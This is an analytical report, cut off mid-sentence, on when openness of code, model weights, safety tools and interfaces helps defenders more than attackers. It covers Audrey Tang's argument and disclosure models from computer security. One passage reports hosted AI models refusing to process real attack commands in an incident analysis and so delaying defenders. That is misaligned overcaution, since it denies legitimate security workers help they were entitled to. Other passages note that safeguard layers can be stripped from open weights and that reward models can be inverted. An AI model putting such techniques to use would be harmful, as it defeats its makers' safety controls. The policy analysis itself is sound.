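# When openness favours defence: the case for requiring interoperability and shared safety baselines, from browsers and social media to frontier AI

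## The claim, its terms and its steps

Companies that build browsers, social networks and AI systems choose how much of their work outsiders may inspect, copy or connect to, but governments sometimes override that choice. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister and now its cyber ambassador, said in a published conversation that policymakers can require interoperability and shared safety baselines if "defense-dominant openness does not raise risk". Tang sees this logic already at work in browsers and, increasingly, in social media.

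Openness here means making something available to outsiders: source code, the weights of an AI model, a safety tool or an interface. It is defence-dominant when it adds more to defenders' ability to prevent harm than to attackers' ability to cause it. Interoperability is the ability of rival products to work together through a shared interface or protocol, without their makers disclosing their code. A shared safety baseline is a minimum set of safety or security requirements that every participant in a market or network must meet. In *Interview with Dong-A Ilbo*, Tang (2025) describes Taiwan's baseline for online advertising, under which advertisers must sign their ads digitally and a platform that carries an unsigned ad is liable for the full damage if someone loses money to a scam.

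Tang made the remark almost as an aside, just after comparing OpenAI's early structure, a capped-profit company under a nonprofit, to that of Mozilla, whose foundation owns the company behind the Firefox browser. The entry has no date, but its number in Tang's public archive falls between those of entries from a conversation on 21 August 2025 and a newspaper interview on 28 October 2025, which suggests but doesn't prove that it dates from between the two. Tang also has a connection to one of the two precedents, as the host of *Interview with Alec McDonald* (2025) introduced Tang as a senior adviser to the Mozilla Foundation.

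Tang makes the argument in only two sentences, so anyone assessing it has to supply the missing steps. Tang's other statements help with some of them.

### Four things a company can open

Arguments about "open" and "closed" AI tend to conflate several kinds of openness. In *Unbundling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) trace this habit to open source software, where openness mostly meant access to source code. They split an AI system into seven components (compute, data, source code, model weights, system prompts, operational controls and records, and the people involved) and argue that each has its own degree of openness, with its own costs and benefits. They complain that policymakers rarely make these distinctions. A 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration dealt almost entirely with weights, and the Trump administration's AI Action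 Plan treats "open source" and "open weight" as the same thing.

Tang's argument relies on a shorter list of kinds of openness, of which open code is the most familiar. A developer publishes the human-readable source of a program, as Mozilla does with Firefox, and anyone may read it, look for flaws in it or fork it (start a separate version). Tang (2026) contrasts this with Apple's assistant Siri. If Siri fails to recognise a regional accent, its speakers can complain to Apple, but they cannot ask anyone else to maintain a version that understands them. Attackers can read open code too, and a published fix shows them where the flaw was. Users stay vulnerable during the patch gap, the time between a security fix becoming visible to outsiders and its installation on users' machines.

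Open weights are the trained parameters of an AI model, such as Meta's Llama, published so that anyone can download, run and alter them. Tang (2025) described such a model as just a file of a few hundred gigabytes, from which people can surgically remove the layers that keep its behaviour within its maker's limits. Tang was talking about people in China getting around censorship, and saw this as a good thing. But a fraudster can remove the same layers, and a developer who regrets releasing the weights cannot recall them.

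An open safety tool is software that outsiders can run themselves to detect or block harm. Everyday spam filters like SpamAssassin are one example, and a newer one is OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which checks text against a written policy. Tang runs it on a laptop and likes that each community can write its own policy for it. gpt-oss-safeguard is also an open-weight model, but this report groups it with safety tools because of what it is used for.

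A company with an open interface publishes the rules for connecting to its product but may keep everything else private. Email works this way, so a Gmail user can write to an Outlook user even though neither Google nor Microsoft has shown the other its code.

These differences matter because Tang's sentence starts with openness in general and ends with interoperability, which needs only an open interface. The argument has to be about the same kind of openness throughout, because open interfaces may not help defenders even if published code does. A messaging service that lets rival services connect to it takes on some of their security failings, regardless of who can read its source code.

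### The argument in five premises

Written out, it runs like this:

1. Some openness favours defence.
2. Openness that favours defence does not raise total risk.
3. Where openness does not raise total risk, safety is no objection to it.
4. A government may therefore require it, together with a shared safety baseline.
5. Browsers and social media show such requirements working, and AI is like them in the ways that matter.

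Tang supports the first premise with a maxim from computer security, "The enemy already knows the system", which Tang describes as thirty years of consensus in the field. Attackers will learn how a system works sooner or later. That is a serious problem for a defender who has relied on keeping the whole design secret, but not for one who has guarded only the keys. Public blueprints also allow friends to help with repairs and block an attacker's path. Tang has also said that open source "does not inherently guarantee greater safety", and that its potential for safety depends on responsible disclosure of flaws and on collaborative red teaming, in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weak points.

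The first premise appears to conflict with Tang's Dong-A Ilbo interview, which called the present landscape "offense-dominant" and said that AI strengthens attackers far more than defenders. On this account, finding a vulnerability with AI is easy, while designing a system without any is hard. Both statements can be true, because the interview describes who is winning now and the premise concerns what a particular act of publication would change. If attackers succeed nine times in ten and a published tool reduces that to seven, publication has favoured defence even though attackers still usually succeed. The general state of cybersecurity therefore cannot settle the premise in either direction, and doing so takes evidence about the particular thing someone proposes to open.

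The fifth premise also has a gap. Experience with browsers covers open code and common web standards, while experience with social media mostly covers open interfaces. Neither industry relied on publishing trained AI weights for interoperability, so even a flawless record in both would not establish the case for open weights.

### A better balance can come with more harm

The second premise doesn't follow from the first, because defenders can become better at stopping each attack while the number of successful attacks rises. In an invented example, a company publishes its code, outsiders find and fix flaws, and the share of attacks that succeed falls from 10% to 6%. The published code also makes attacks easier to prepare, so attempts rise from 100 a year to 300. Successful attacks therefore rise from 10 a year to 18, an increase of 80%.

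Expected harm is the product of three things: the number of attempts *N*, the chance *p* that an attempt succeeds, and the average loss *L* from a success. Openness lowers expected harm only if

(*N*₁ / *N*₀) × (*p*₁ / *p*₀) × (*L*₁ / *L*₀) < 1,

where 0 marks the closed case and 1 the open one. In the example the first two ratios are 3 and 0.6, which multiply to 1.8. With losses unchanged, openness would have paid off only as long as attempts stayed at 166 or fewer. With 300 attempts, the average loss would have to fall by more than 44% to make up for them.

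A supporter could reply that the extra attempts are themselves an added ability to cause harm, so the openness in the example was never defence-dominant. That is a fair way to use the term, and it makes the second premise true by definition, but it moves the difficulty to the first premise. To show that some openness favours defence, one would then need to know how many new people will try an attack and how often. The argument needs this information under either definition, and it is much harder to find out than how often attacks succeed.

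Averages also don't show how bad the worst case could be. Tang has contrasted two approaches to it. People in cybersecurity assume that breaches will happen and manage them with bug bounties, drills, responsible disclosure and safety margins. Nuclear non-proliferation sets a threshold of uranium concentration, below which everybody can take part and above which essentially nobody can. The cybersecurity approach suits losses that a society can absorb and learn from, but it suits a single unrecoverable loss much less well. If publication lowers the chance of success per attempt from 0.1% to 0.06%, but attempts again rise from 100 to 300, the chance of at least one success rises from about 9.5% to about 16.5%, assuming the attempts are independent.

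This doesn't show that openness usually raises risk, because the result depends on what openness is compared with. The comparison should measure marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools and knowledge. Attackers often have a substitute, another route to the same capability, such as a rival model, theft or independent discovery. Suppose that 150 of the 200 extra attempts would have happened anyway through a substitute, against a system whose flaws nobody had fixed. The closed case then has 250 attempts at a 10% success rate, or 25 successes, compared with 18 under openness, so publication prevents seven.

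The third premise is weaker than it looks for a related reason. It only compares opening something with keeping it closed. One option it leaves out is a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get a capability before it is released to everyone. If a system would suffer 10 successful attacks if kept closed, 8 if published immediately and 5 if published after such a window, then openness does not raise risk, but safety is still a good reason to wait.

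### Permitting and requiring

If the first three premises hold for a product, there is no safety objection to openness. That is enough to justify permitting openness, but not requiring it. To override an owner's choice, a government also needs a benefit, a reason why the owner won't provide it voluntarily, and a rule whose burden is proportionate. For example, there is no safety objection to restaurants publishing their recipes, but governments don't require them to. Many governments do require restaurants to disclose allergens, which is a baseline.

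Tang does give a positive reason for requiring interoperability, but it has little to do with attackers. In the August 2025 conversation, Tang said that openness becomes a problem when a society allows a monopoly that people cannot leave, and gave TikTok as the example. As Tang recounted the research, an average American undergraduate would want about $60 a month to leave the app on their own, but would pay about $30 a month for themselves and everyone around them to move at the same time. Each student stays because the others do, and no individual can fix this by choosing differently, so there is a role for legislation. Tang pointed to a Utah law that would oblige TikTok to keep forwarding new likes, reactions and content to a user who had moved to another network, much as a phone number follows its owner to a new carrier. Tang also cited the European Union's interoperability rule for messaging.

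This argument is respectable but narrower than the claim about defence-dominant openness. It supports open interfaces but not open source code, because a student who wants to leave TikTok needs only a forwarding service. It also depends on users finding it hard to leave. Whether users of an AI service are stuck in the same way is a question about markets, which evidence on attack and defence can't settle.

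The first premise is also only that *some* openness favours defence, which is a weak basis for a mandate. A developer who publishes voluntarily can choose which products to open, but a legislator has to regulate a category, which may include products for which openness mostly helps attackers. A shared safety baseline is supposed to limit that damage by setting conditions for taking part. The baseline needs a separate justification, because a good case for one of the two mandates in Tang's phrase could leave the other unsupported. Taiwan's advertising rule, for example, doesn't require platforms to open anything, and a government could impose a similar baseline on wholly closed products.

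### Tang's narrower version

In another conversation Tang made a more modest proposal. Tang said frontier AI developers take from open source without contributing back, mostly because they fear what people would do with openly released frontier models. Tang took the fear seriously, and doubted that many democracies besides Taiwan were ready for such releases. But Tang saw no such offensive use in other parts of the technology, such as reward models, which score a model's outputs during training so that it learns to produce more of what scores well, and constitutional alignment, in which developers train a model against a written set of principles. Neither increases the underlying model's base capability, so on this view opening them would help more communities fit a model to their needs without giving anyone a stronger one. Tang would therefore sort research into defence-oriented and offence-oriented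 work, invest more in the first and make it open source.

This requires much less. It selects the components for which the first two premises are most plausible, and it relies on investment, so it hardly needs the troublesome fourth premise. The main example is ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a project that Tang launched with the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt at the Paris AI Action Summit. One of its targets is AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Mid-sized platforms such as Bluesky, Roblox and Discord would each detect it locally, turn what they find into text that identifies nobody, and share that text instead of relying solely on a central tool like Microsoft's PhotoDNA. The reasoning is that attackers are, as Tang puts it, decentralised, and a centralised defence breaks down against them. Fairness is a second argument. Tang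 said that small operators pay large licence fees for the existing tools and cannot appeal an error outside the big companies' own procedures.

The example comes from one of the project's founders, and it is a favourable one because the material is illegal to host, so platforms need not argue about whether to remove it. The test behind it, whether a component adds base capability, is a useful first check, but a component can add risk without adding capability. Someone with a published filter can privately test ways to evade it. Someone with a reward model and open weights can reverse the sign of the score and train for whatever the developers meant to discourage. Even when used as intended, alignment tools fit a model to the needs of whoever uses them, whether a child-protection team or a gang of fraudsters.

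## When publishing helps defenders more than attackers

In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson traces Tang's maxim about the enemy who already knows the system back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that the security of a military cipher could rest only on its key.

Kerckhoffs's principle is narrower than its use in arguments for openness suggests. It holds that designers should plan for an enemy who knows how the system works, but it doesn't require them to publish the design. It also depends on splitting a system into a design, which is slow to replace, and a key, which its owner can change in minutes. Some secrets can't be split this way, such as the layout of a minefield, which is both the design and the key.

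Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counsellor for privacy, tried to find out how far Kerckhoffs's assumption generalises. He told Full Disclosure, a mailing list where researchers debate security flaws, that this was one way to frame his work.

### Why armies keep secrets and programmers publish

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) started from two slogans that cannot both hold everywhere, the programmers' "no security through obscurity" and "loose lips sink ships" from the Second World War. He asked how much a disclosure helps attackers, by pointing out a weakness they would have missed, and how much it helps defenders, by teaching them a fix or alerting more of them. Rating each effect as high or low gives four cases.

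| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain | Open source |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

Publication clearly improves security in the open-source case and harms it in the military one. Where it would help attackers and defenders a lot, it makes more sense to tell only selected defenders, as banks might do with the details of a fraud in progress. The table ranks effects only as "high" or "low", without numbers, as Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) pointed out, so it cannot show how much one effect must outweigh the other.

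Swire's explanation for the difference is more useful than the table. In an earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), he imagined a pit covered with leaves on the path to a house. The pit works well against the first trespasser, but stops working once a trespasser has survived it or told his friends where it is. The value of secrecy therefore depends on whether attackers can make repeated attempts, learn from them and share what they learn.

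Anyone can attack a program at home for almost nothing, whereas soldiers die assaulting a fortress, and one who finds a trap may not live to report it. Swire gives the example of a program with twelve ways in, eleven of which freeze it permanently. An attacker who has one copy and chooses at random will probably freeze it, but one with a dozen copies is sure to get in by trying a different way into each. That attacker can then post the route online, as video-game players do with walkthroughs. At the time, the US military was reporting more than 10,000 attacks a month on its computers.

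A hidden camera differs from the pit because a burglar can pass it many times without learning it is there. Swire therefore thought that, on security grounds alone, open source might suit firewalls and packaged software but not intrusion detection or digital wiretaps.

Secrecy is therefore a weak defence for software. Openness works better only if defenders learn from it too, and Swire expected them to learn more about software than about fortresses. Software is full of bugs that frequent attacks will uncover, so its owner would rather hear about them from friends first. The expertise is also often outside the organisation. A small firm that runs a standard firewall usually knows less about it than outsiders do, whereas an army knows its own walls. An army can also identify its own people and order them to repair a weakness without telling the enemy. Microsoft could not do that with a flaw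 in its Outlook email program, because thousands and perhaps millions of people would need to install the patch, and at least one of them would reveal the flaw.

Swire's other reason makes it harder to separate open interfaces from open code, because an open interface may not be enough for one system's owner to trust another's. For example, a law school that exchanges grades with its university's central computers may want to read the university's code, in case student programmers left a back door in it.

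Attackers don't always learn as fast as the programmers' slogan implies. Security experts told Swire that knowledge of an attack often spreads surprisingly slowly. Many attackers follow a script written by somebody else, and if a step fails they don't know why. Swire concluded that defenders often have time to prepare a patch before they announce a flaw. He also compared the open-source position to the strongest version of the efficient-market hypothesis, in which prices already reflect everything anyone knows. Shostack + Friends Blog argued that this comparison overstates what the position requires, which is only that attackers already know enough.

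A critic on the Full Disclosure mailing list called the analogies between physical and computer security worthless and said Swire had not proved his principle about first-time attacks. Swire did have little data, and he called for research on how quickly attackers learn of known flaws. But the criticism weakens the narrower point less, which is that secrecy protects poorly against someone who can probe easily and often.

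### When opening code makes no difference

Swire's model suggests that open code should usually be safer. But in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Anderson found that, under standard assumptions, opening a system helps attackers and defenders equally.

His argument uses a model of how software becomes more reliable as people test it. Each bug *i* has its own rate *E*ᵢ at which random tests expose it, so the chance that it survives *t* tests is e^(−*E*ᵢ*t*). Testers soon find the bugs that are easy to trigger, and the remaining ones are rarer and rarer. For a large stock of bugs, the chance *E* that the next test causes a failure settles at about

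*E* ≈ *K* / *t*,

where *K* depends on the quality of the original code. Ten times as much testing makes failures ten times rarer.

Suppose that closing the source makes every bug λ times harder to find. An attacker now gets only 1/λ as much out of each test. But if the defenders also had to work without the source, their *t* tests were worth only *t*/λ, and more bugs remain. The two effects cancel:

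*E* ≈ (1/λ) × *K* / (*t*/λ) = *K* / *t*.

For example, suppose λ is 5, the top of a range that Anderson cites for mature systems, and defenders have tested a program for 10,000 hours. If the code is open, an attacker needs roughly another 10,000 hours to find a flaw. If it is closed, the defenders' testing was only as effective as 2,000 hours with the source. An attacker with the source could then find a flaw in about 2,000 hours, but without it the search takes five times as long, or about 10,000 hours again.

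The tie depends on secrecy slowing both sides. If the company's engineers did all the testing with access to the source and only attackers had to work without it, attackers would need 50,000 hours. Anderson replies that a large commercial product soon has tens of thousands of outside testers who never see the source, and that their effort outweighs the engineers' even if λ is 100. That is plausible for a word processor, but less so for a product that few outsiders test, whose maker could keep most of the advantage.

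Anderson also assumed that there are enough bugs for statistics to work, that the bugs are independent, that people find them at random and that defenders fix them immediately. He didn't believe real systems met all these assumptions. He compared his result to the theorem in auction theory that all well-behaved auctions raise the same revenue. Real auctions don't, and the theorem is useful because it helps economists work out why.

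Time matters because *K*/*t* describes only the long run. When a researcher publishes a new kind of attack, anyone can search the Linux source code for places where it might work, while trying it on Windows takes more effort. Open code can therefore give attackers a head start, which is longer when defenders are slow. Anderson cites a finding that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. Customers may also have good reason to delay an update, because it could break a critical system. Anderson thought such delays might be the dominant factor in network security at the time, since most attacks used flaws that were already public and patched.

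Bugs can also be related, so finding one can lead to others. Banks protected cash-machine PINs for about 20 years with specialised processors that few outsiders examined. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Secrecy had delayed the attacks, but it had also kept away people who might have found the weakness earlier, when it was cheaper to fix.

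The threat of publication also helps defenders because, without it, vendors may never fix a flaw. Anderson's team had long dealt with vendors who kept quiet about flaws and shipped patches only when publicity forced them to. One vendor spent a nine-month grace period arguing about which department was to blame. Programmers may also write more carefully if they expect strangers to read their code.

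Attackers need to find only one bug, and they keep this advantage whether the source is open or closed. In Anderson's extreme example, a program has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker will find one of them in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs, but the chance that these include the attacker's bug is only 0.1%.

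### From software flaws to research

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, extended the question from software to scientific publication. They wrote after a dispute about GPT-2, a text-generating model. In February 2019, OpenAI at first withheld the larger versions for fear of misuse. It described its staged release as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a computer security term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. OpenAI's critics also drew on computer security. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model to show that withholding it was futile, and one of them objected that software researchers often delay publication by only about a month. Shevlane and Dafoe worried about applying ideas from computer security to AI research.

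Whether publishing helps defenders more than attackers depends partly on what attackers would know without the publication, and whether they could use what it reveals. Defenders may also have known already, or be unable to use what they learn. The benefit to them also depends on how many more people would work on a solution, whether a good one exists and how much it costs to spread.

A publication most helps people who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a group that Shevlane and Dafoe place in a "Goldilocks zone". A scientific insight helps experts who nearly had it themselves, working code helps the less skilled, and trained weights help those who couldn't pay for the training. A small gang may therefore gain knowledge from a release that a foreign intelligence service would have had anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging a release by the most capable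 attackers alone.

They also reject a common excuse for publishing, that another research group will soon publish the same thing. If every group reasons this way, they all publish. A researcher should instead ask what the whole field ought to do. This matters in practice for governments, because a rule that binds every developer in a country removes some of the other sources each developer could have pointed to. The same material could still come from developers abroad, thieves or independent discoverers.

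Software does well on these tests. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and distribute it over the internet. Other fields do worse. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and knew of no complete remedy except to give up master keys. Even then, somebody would have to change the locks by hand. Some viruses have no vaccine. A blueprint for a uranium centrifuge helps a country make a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a shelter.

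Shevlane and Dafoe think many misuses of AI are more like flaws in locks than flaws in software, which can be patched. Criminals had already used generated speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which no patch can fix. Software that detects generated speech or text might help, but a phone company would have to monitor ordinary calls to use it. Grover's developers, whose model writes fake news articles, found that articles which got past their detector were harder to detect afterwards unless they retrained the detector on many of them.

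Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They call their analysis preliminary and support it with cases and reasoning rather than measurements. Their reasoning is about what the attacker exploits, so it applies least where people use AI to attack software, which can be patched. But it is a good reason not to assume that what worked for software will work for AI.

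### Five conditions

The four lines of argument overlap enough to give a short list. Openness is likely to favour defence if:

1. Attackers would learn it anyway, by discovery, theft, purchase or from one another, and not much later.
2. Defenders can use it, which takes skill, time and the authority to change whatever is at risk.
3. A fix exists that removes the weakness or makes it much less harmful.
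4. The fix reaches those at risk before attackers exploit the weakness.
5. A mistaken release can be reversed, or its harm is bounded.

Kerckhoffs's principle assumes condition 1, and Swire's account of repeated attacks explains when that assumption is safe. Conditions 2 to 4 are the steps by which publication leads to protection, and the protection fails if any of them does. For example, even a perfect patch is useless if nobody installs it. Condition 5 has no direct counterpart in Swire's or Anderson's models, where a defender can usually repair the damage. It comes from cases like the centrifuge, and it limits the harm if a judgement about the other four conditions turns out to be wrong.

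A release doesn't have to meet every condition equally well. If attackers already have everything in it, even a small benefit to defenders is enough to justify publishing. Otherwise, the case for publishing has to rest on conditions 2 to 4, and the benefit has to be large.

### One flaw, from discovery to repair

Suppose 100,000 web servers unpack compressed files with an open-source program that has a flaw. A specially made file overruns the program's memory and gives its sender control of the server. A researcher finds the flaw, and if she reports it, the maintainers will publish a fix.

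Attackers might find the flaw even if nobody publishes it, since they can read the same code and test the program themselves. Suppose they have a 30% chance of finding it over the program's remaining life. The maintainers can use the report to fix the flaw, because they understand the code and have the authority to change it. The fix takes a few lines, which check the size of the file before the program copies it. Server owners then only need to install the update.

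The fix is less certain to arrive in time, because during the patch gap attackers can compare the old code with the new and work out what changed. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, the security engineer Eric Rescorla cites a finding by Browne and colleagues that the total number of exploits grows roughly with the square root of the time since disclosure. At that rate, half of the attacks in the first 100 days come in the first 25. Meanwhile, many machines stay vulnerable for months. Suppose attackers would compromise 1,000 servers if owners installed the fix by hand, and 100 if it installed itself. Automatic installation would then protect 900 servers.

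On the last condition, nobody can take the information back, but the harm is limited. Each update leaves attackers with fewer targets, and they can take over at most 100,000 servers, though that limit is less reassuring if some of those servers control a power grid.

Rescorla's model combines most of this into one rule. Disclosure leads to a cost *C*pub from attacks after the flaw becomes public. If the finder keeps quiet, there may never be any cost. But with probability *p* an attacker finds the flaw, uses it secretly at a cost *C*priv and is eventually noticed, after which the public attacks follow as well. Disclosure reduces expected losses only if

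*p* × (*C*priv + *C*pub) > *C*pub.

Suppose secret attacks would compromise 500 servers and there is a 30% chance that attackers rediscover the flaw. With manual updates, keeping quiet leads to an expected 0.3 × (500 + 1,000) = 450 intrusions, while disclosure leads to 1,000. With automatic updates, keeping quiet leads to 0.3 × (500 + 100) = 180 and disclosure to 100, so disclosure is better. It becomes the better choice once the chance of rediscovery exceeds 17%, compared with 67% for manual updates. Faster updates can make up for considerable uncertainty about what attackers would have found on their own.

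The rule may understate the benefits of disclosure. It is based only on intrusions and leaves out any pressure that publicity puts on vendors to write safer software, an effect for which Rescorla found no good data. It also treats each flaw separately, although finding one may help maintainers find many more. However, Rescorla also assumed that only attackers rediscover flaws, which makes disclosure look better than it is.

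### What researchers have measured

Whether publishing helps defenders more than attackers depends on two empirical questions: how likely two people are to find the same flaw, and whether finding and fixing flaws leaves noticeably fewer of them.

Rescorla tried to derive the first from the second. Suppose a program has *V*all flaws, people find *V*found of them during its life, and each remaining flaw is equally likely to be found next. The chance of rediscovery is then at most *V*found / *V*all. With 40 discoveries out of 1,000 flaws, it is at most 4%, too low to justify disclosure in either version of the example. Nobody can count *V*all directly, but if a program is running out of flaws, discoveries should slow down, and the rate of slowing gives an estimate of *V*all. In one of Rescorla's models, the discovery rate falls as *Nb*e^(−*bt*), where *N* is the number of flaws at the start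 and *b* is how fast people work through them.

Rescorla applied this approach to public records of vulnerabilities in individual software releases. He could not rule out that vulnerabilities are discovered at a constant rate over long periods. The two programs with the longest records, Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, showed a much slower decline than an earlier study had found for bugs in the Linux and BSD kernels. If the rate is constant, the supply of flaws is effectively endless, so fixing one hardly improves the program, and an attacker would rarely have found the same one. Rescorla concluded that there was no reason to believe disclosure reduces the overall cost of intrusions.

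That is a serious challenge to the open-source view, because it undermines condition 1 in the case that is supposed to satisfy it best. The challenge is weaker than it first sounds, though, because the study failed to rule out a constant rate but did not show that the rate is constant. Its data also leave out flaws that nobody found during the study. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that people find flaws in no particular order. Rescorla acknowledged that if they found them in a fixed order, someone else would soon find a flaw that its first finder had kept quiet about. Discovery would come closer to a fixed order if searchers looked for the same newly published type of flaw, or if many people used the same AI tool, of the kind now finding bugs in Firefox, on the same code.

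Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, got a more encouraging result from OpenBSD, an open-source operating system. They followed it through 15 versions over seven and a half years and separated the original code from later additions, since flaws in new code can hide an improvement in the old. In the latest version, 61% of the lines predated the study and had not changed since, and 62% of the reported vulnerabilities had also been there from the beginning. They found strong statistical evidence that the rate at which people reported these original vulnerabilities fell over time. In the code that each version added or altered, they counted between 0 and 0.033 reported vulnerabilities per thousand lines, though they expected those densities to rise as people reported more.

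A longer study by Shi, Zou and colleagues, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, supports this finding. It extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years, from 1998 to 2020, and added nine years of Firefox. Both became less vulnerable with time, although recent developers did not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors. This fits Anderson's expectation that newly added code would be the main influence on a mature program's reliability. Repairing flaws can make software more secure, at least in these two projects, but a developer who keeps adding features may never get the full benefit.

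Counts of reported flaws are an awkward measure of security, however, because they also depend on how hard people look. In *Software Security Economics*, Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla, 66 for the Apache web server and 21 for Apache Tomcat, a related server program. If flaws were becoming scarcer and harder to fix, the rate of fixes should have fallen. In Mozilla's case, the number of people committing fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. Fixes can therefore become less frequent because fewer people are working on security, or more frequent because a project has started to take it seriously.

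None of these figures isolates the effect of openness. OpenBSD and Firefox were open throughout, and there is no closed version of OpenBSD for comparison. Anderson roughly compared Linux and Windows, each of which had about 50 reported vulnerabilities a year. Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users, so if users' testing were all that mattered, it should have been 10 to 20 times as reliable. He inferred that Linux made up the difference through better code or more effective testing. The comparison is suggestive, but Windows was also a more attractive target, and the two systems differed in many ways besides access to the source code. Anderson thought it would be particularly interesting to study a program that had split into open and closed versions, where both would at least start with the same bugs.

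## Whom a restriction delays: a model with numbers

Two of the five conditions are about time: whether attackers would soon learn the same thing anyway, and whether a fix reaches people first. Rescorla's rule compares only disclosure with silence, but someone who finds a flaw can also choose when to publish it.

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, studied how long a vendor should have to release a patch before a flaw becomes public. In their model, a public-interest body such as CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of software flaws, sets this protected period. Without a deadline, the vendor may delay the patch, but if the deadline is too short, the patch may be late or badly made. The best deadline is therefore somewhere in between, and the software industry settled on 90 days, sometimes with 30 more.

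That arrangement works only while defenders are ahead, and *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI is shrinking their lead. Many people can now find the same flaw cheaply, and turning a patch into an attack now takes hours instead of days or weeks.

### When both sides get better tools

AI also helps defenders find flaws, so it matters what happens when both sides improve together. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied this for several kinds of conflict, including the search for software flaws. Suppose a program has *N* flaws. Attackers search hard enough to find *A* of them and defenders hard enough to find *D*, and the two searches are independent. Attackers can use only the flaws that defenders missed, so on average they end up with

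*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

usable flaws, as long as neither *A* nor *D* exceeds *N*.

If the program has ten flaws and each side finds one, attackers can expect 0.9 usable flaws, because the defenders have probably found a different one. That number rises to 2.5 if each side finds five, then falls to 1.6 at eight each and zero at ten. Better tools on both sides therefore help attackers until each side finds half the flaws, and help defenders after that. Rescorla's doubts about rediscovery fit the early part of this curve, where the two sides rarely find the same flaw.

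The reversal happens only if defenders can eventually cover every point of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a warship can do this against missiles. Suppose each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping its target. If attackers fire ten missiles and the ship fires ten interceptors, two missiles get through on average. With 100 of each, 20 get through, so more spending on both sides makes the attack worse for the ship.

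Software looks more promising for defenders, who might one day find most flaws faster than programmers add new ones. They would benefit sooner if AI tools led everyone to the same flaws. However, Garfinkel and Dafoe count a flaw as harmless once a defender has found it, which leaves out the patch gap.

Landolt and colleagues do include that gap. In their model, attackers only have to find a flaw and build a working attack, while defenders have to find it, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. If both sides get a new AI model on the same day, defenders still have more steps to complete. Giving it to defenders early lets them start sooner, and in the paper's calculations this was the best policy for both the defenders and the lab. The estimates of what each AI model can do came from a panel of language models, so the results are no more reliable than those estimates.

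The numbers also depend on the assumption that both sides stay at the previous generation if the lab withholds a model altogether. That assumption would be false for attackers who could get an equivalent model elsewhere.

### Three groups looking for a substitute

In the preprint *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) drops that assumption and asks how long a restriction would delay each group. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, may be able to steal a model's weights, train a copy on its answers or use a comparable foreign model. Defenders, the many separate people and organisations that maintain and protect software, often lack these options. Opportunists would misuse a model that was free and easy to get, but wouldn't go to much trouble to find one.

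The lab has four options. It can keep the model behind an interface, where it can monitor users and cut them off. It can give selected defenders early access and then publish the weights. Or it can publish the weights immediately, either with default safeguards or with almost none. Sophisticated attackers can remove the safeguards, but many opportunists may not. The safeguards can therefore prevent some harm, though they also get in the way of legitimate work.

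Restrictions on hosted models can also delay defenders. Commey cites a July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but these refused to process the real attack commands, so the investigators completed the analysis with a model on their own machines. This single incident doesn't show how often such refusals delay defenders or by how much.

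Under a restriction, each group looks for a substitute that is good enough for its task. Its chance of getting one in any short period stays the same however long it has been looking. If the rate is λ a year, the chance of having a substitute after *t* years is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), and the average wait is 1/λ years. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so the average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. These rates are illustrative, and Commey notes that nobody has measured the real waiting times.

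If a group has several independent routes, its rate is the sum of the rates for each route. For example, the attackers' 0.95 could consist of 0.20 for theft, 0.35 for copying a hosted model and 0.40 for a foreign release.

Substitutes would keep appearing even if nobody stole or published anything, because training gets cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, cite an image classifier that cost more than $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 to train to the same accuracy in 2021. The falling cost also suggests that a constant rate is too simple. If building a copy gets cheaper every year, a group that has failed so far has a better chance next year than it had this year. A restriction would then hold off substitutes better at the start than a constant rate with the same average wait implies.

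### What a release adds

One way to compare the groups is by how long each of them has the capability. Commey counts later years for less, using a discount rate of ρ a year, so permanent access from today is worth 1/ρ years. Under a restriction, a group can expect only

λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

of these discounted years. With Commey's ρ of 0.35, access from today is worth 2.86 years. A restriction leaves attackers with 2.09 and defenders with 1.90, so it costs attackers 0.77 years and defenders 0.95. The expression rises with λ, which means that a restriction gives attackers more time with the capability than defenders exactly when attackers find substitutes faster.

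A regulator may care more about who has what on a particular date. Suppose immediate release gives a group *q* units of useful capability. Without the release, the group has a 1 − e^(−λ*t*) chance of having the same capability by time *t* anyway. On average, release therefore adds

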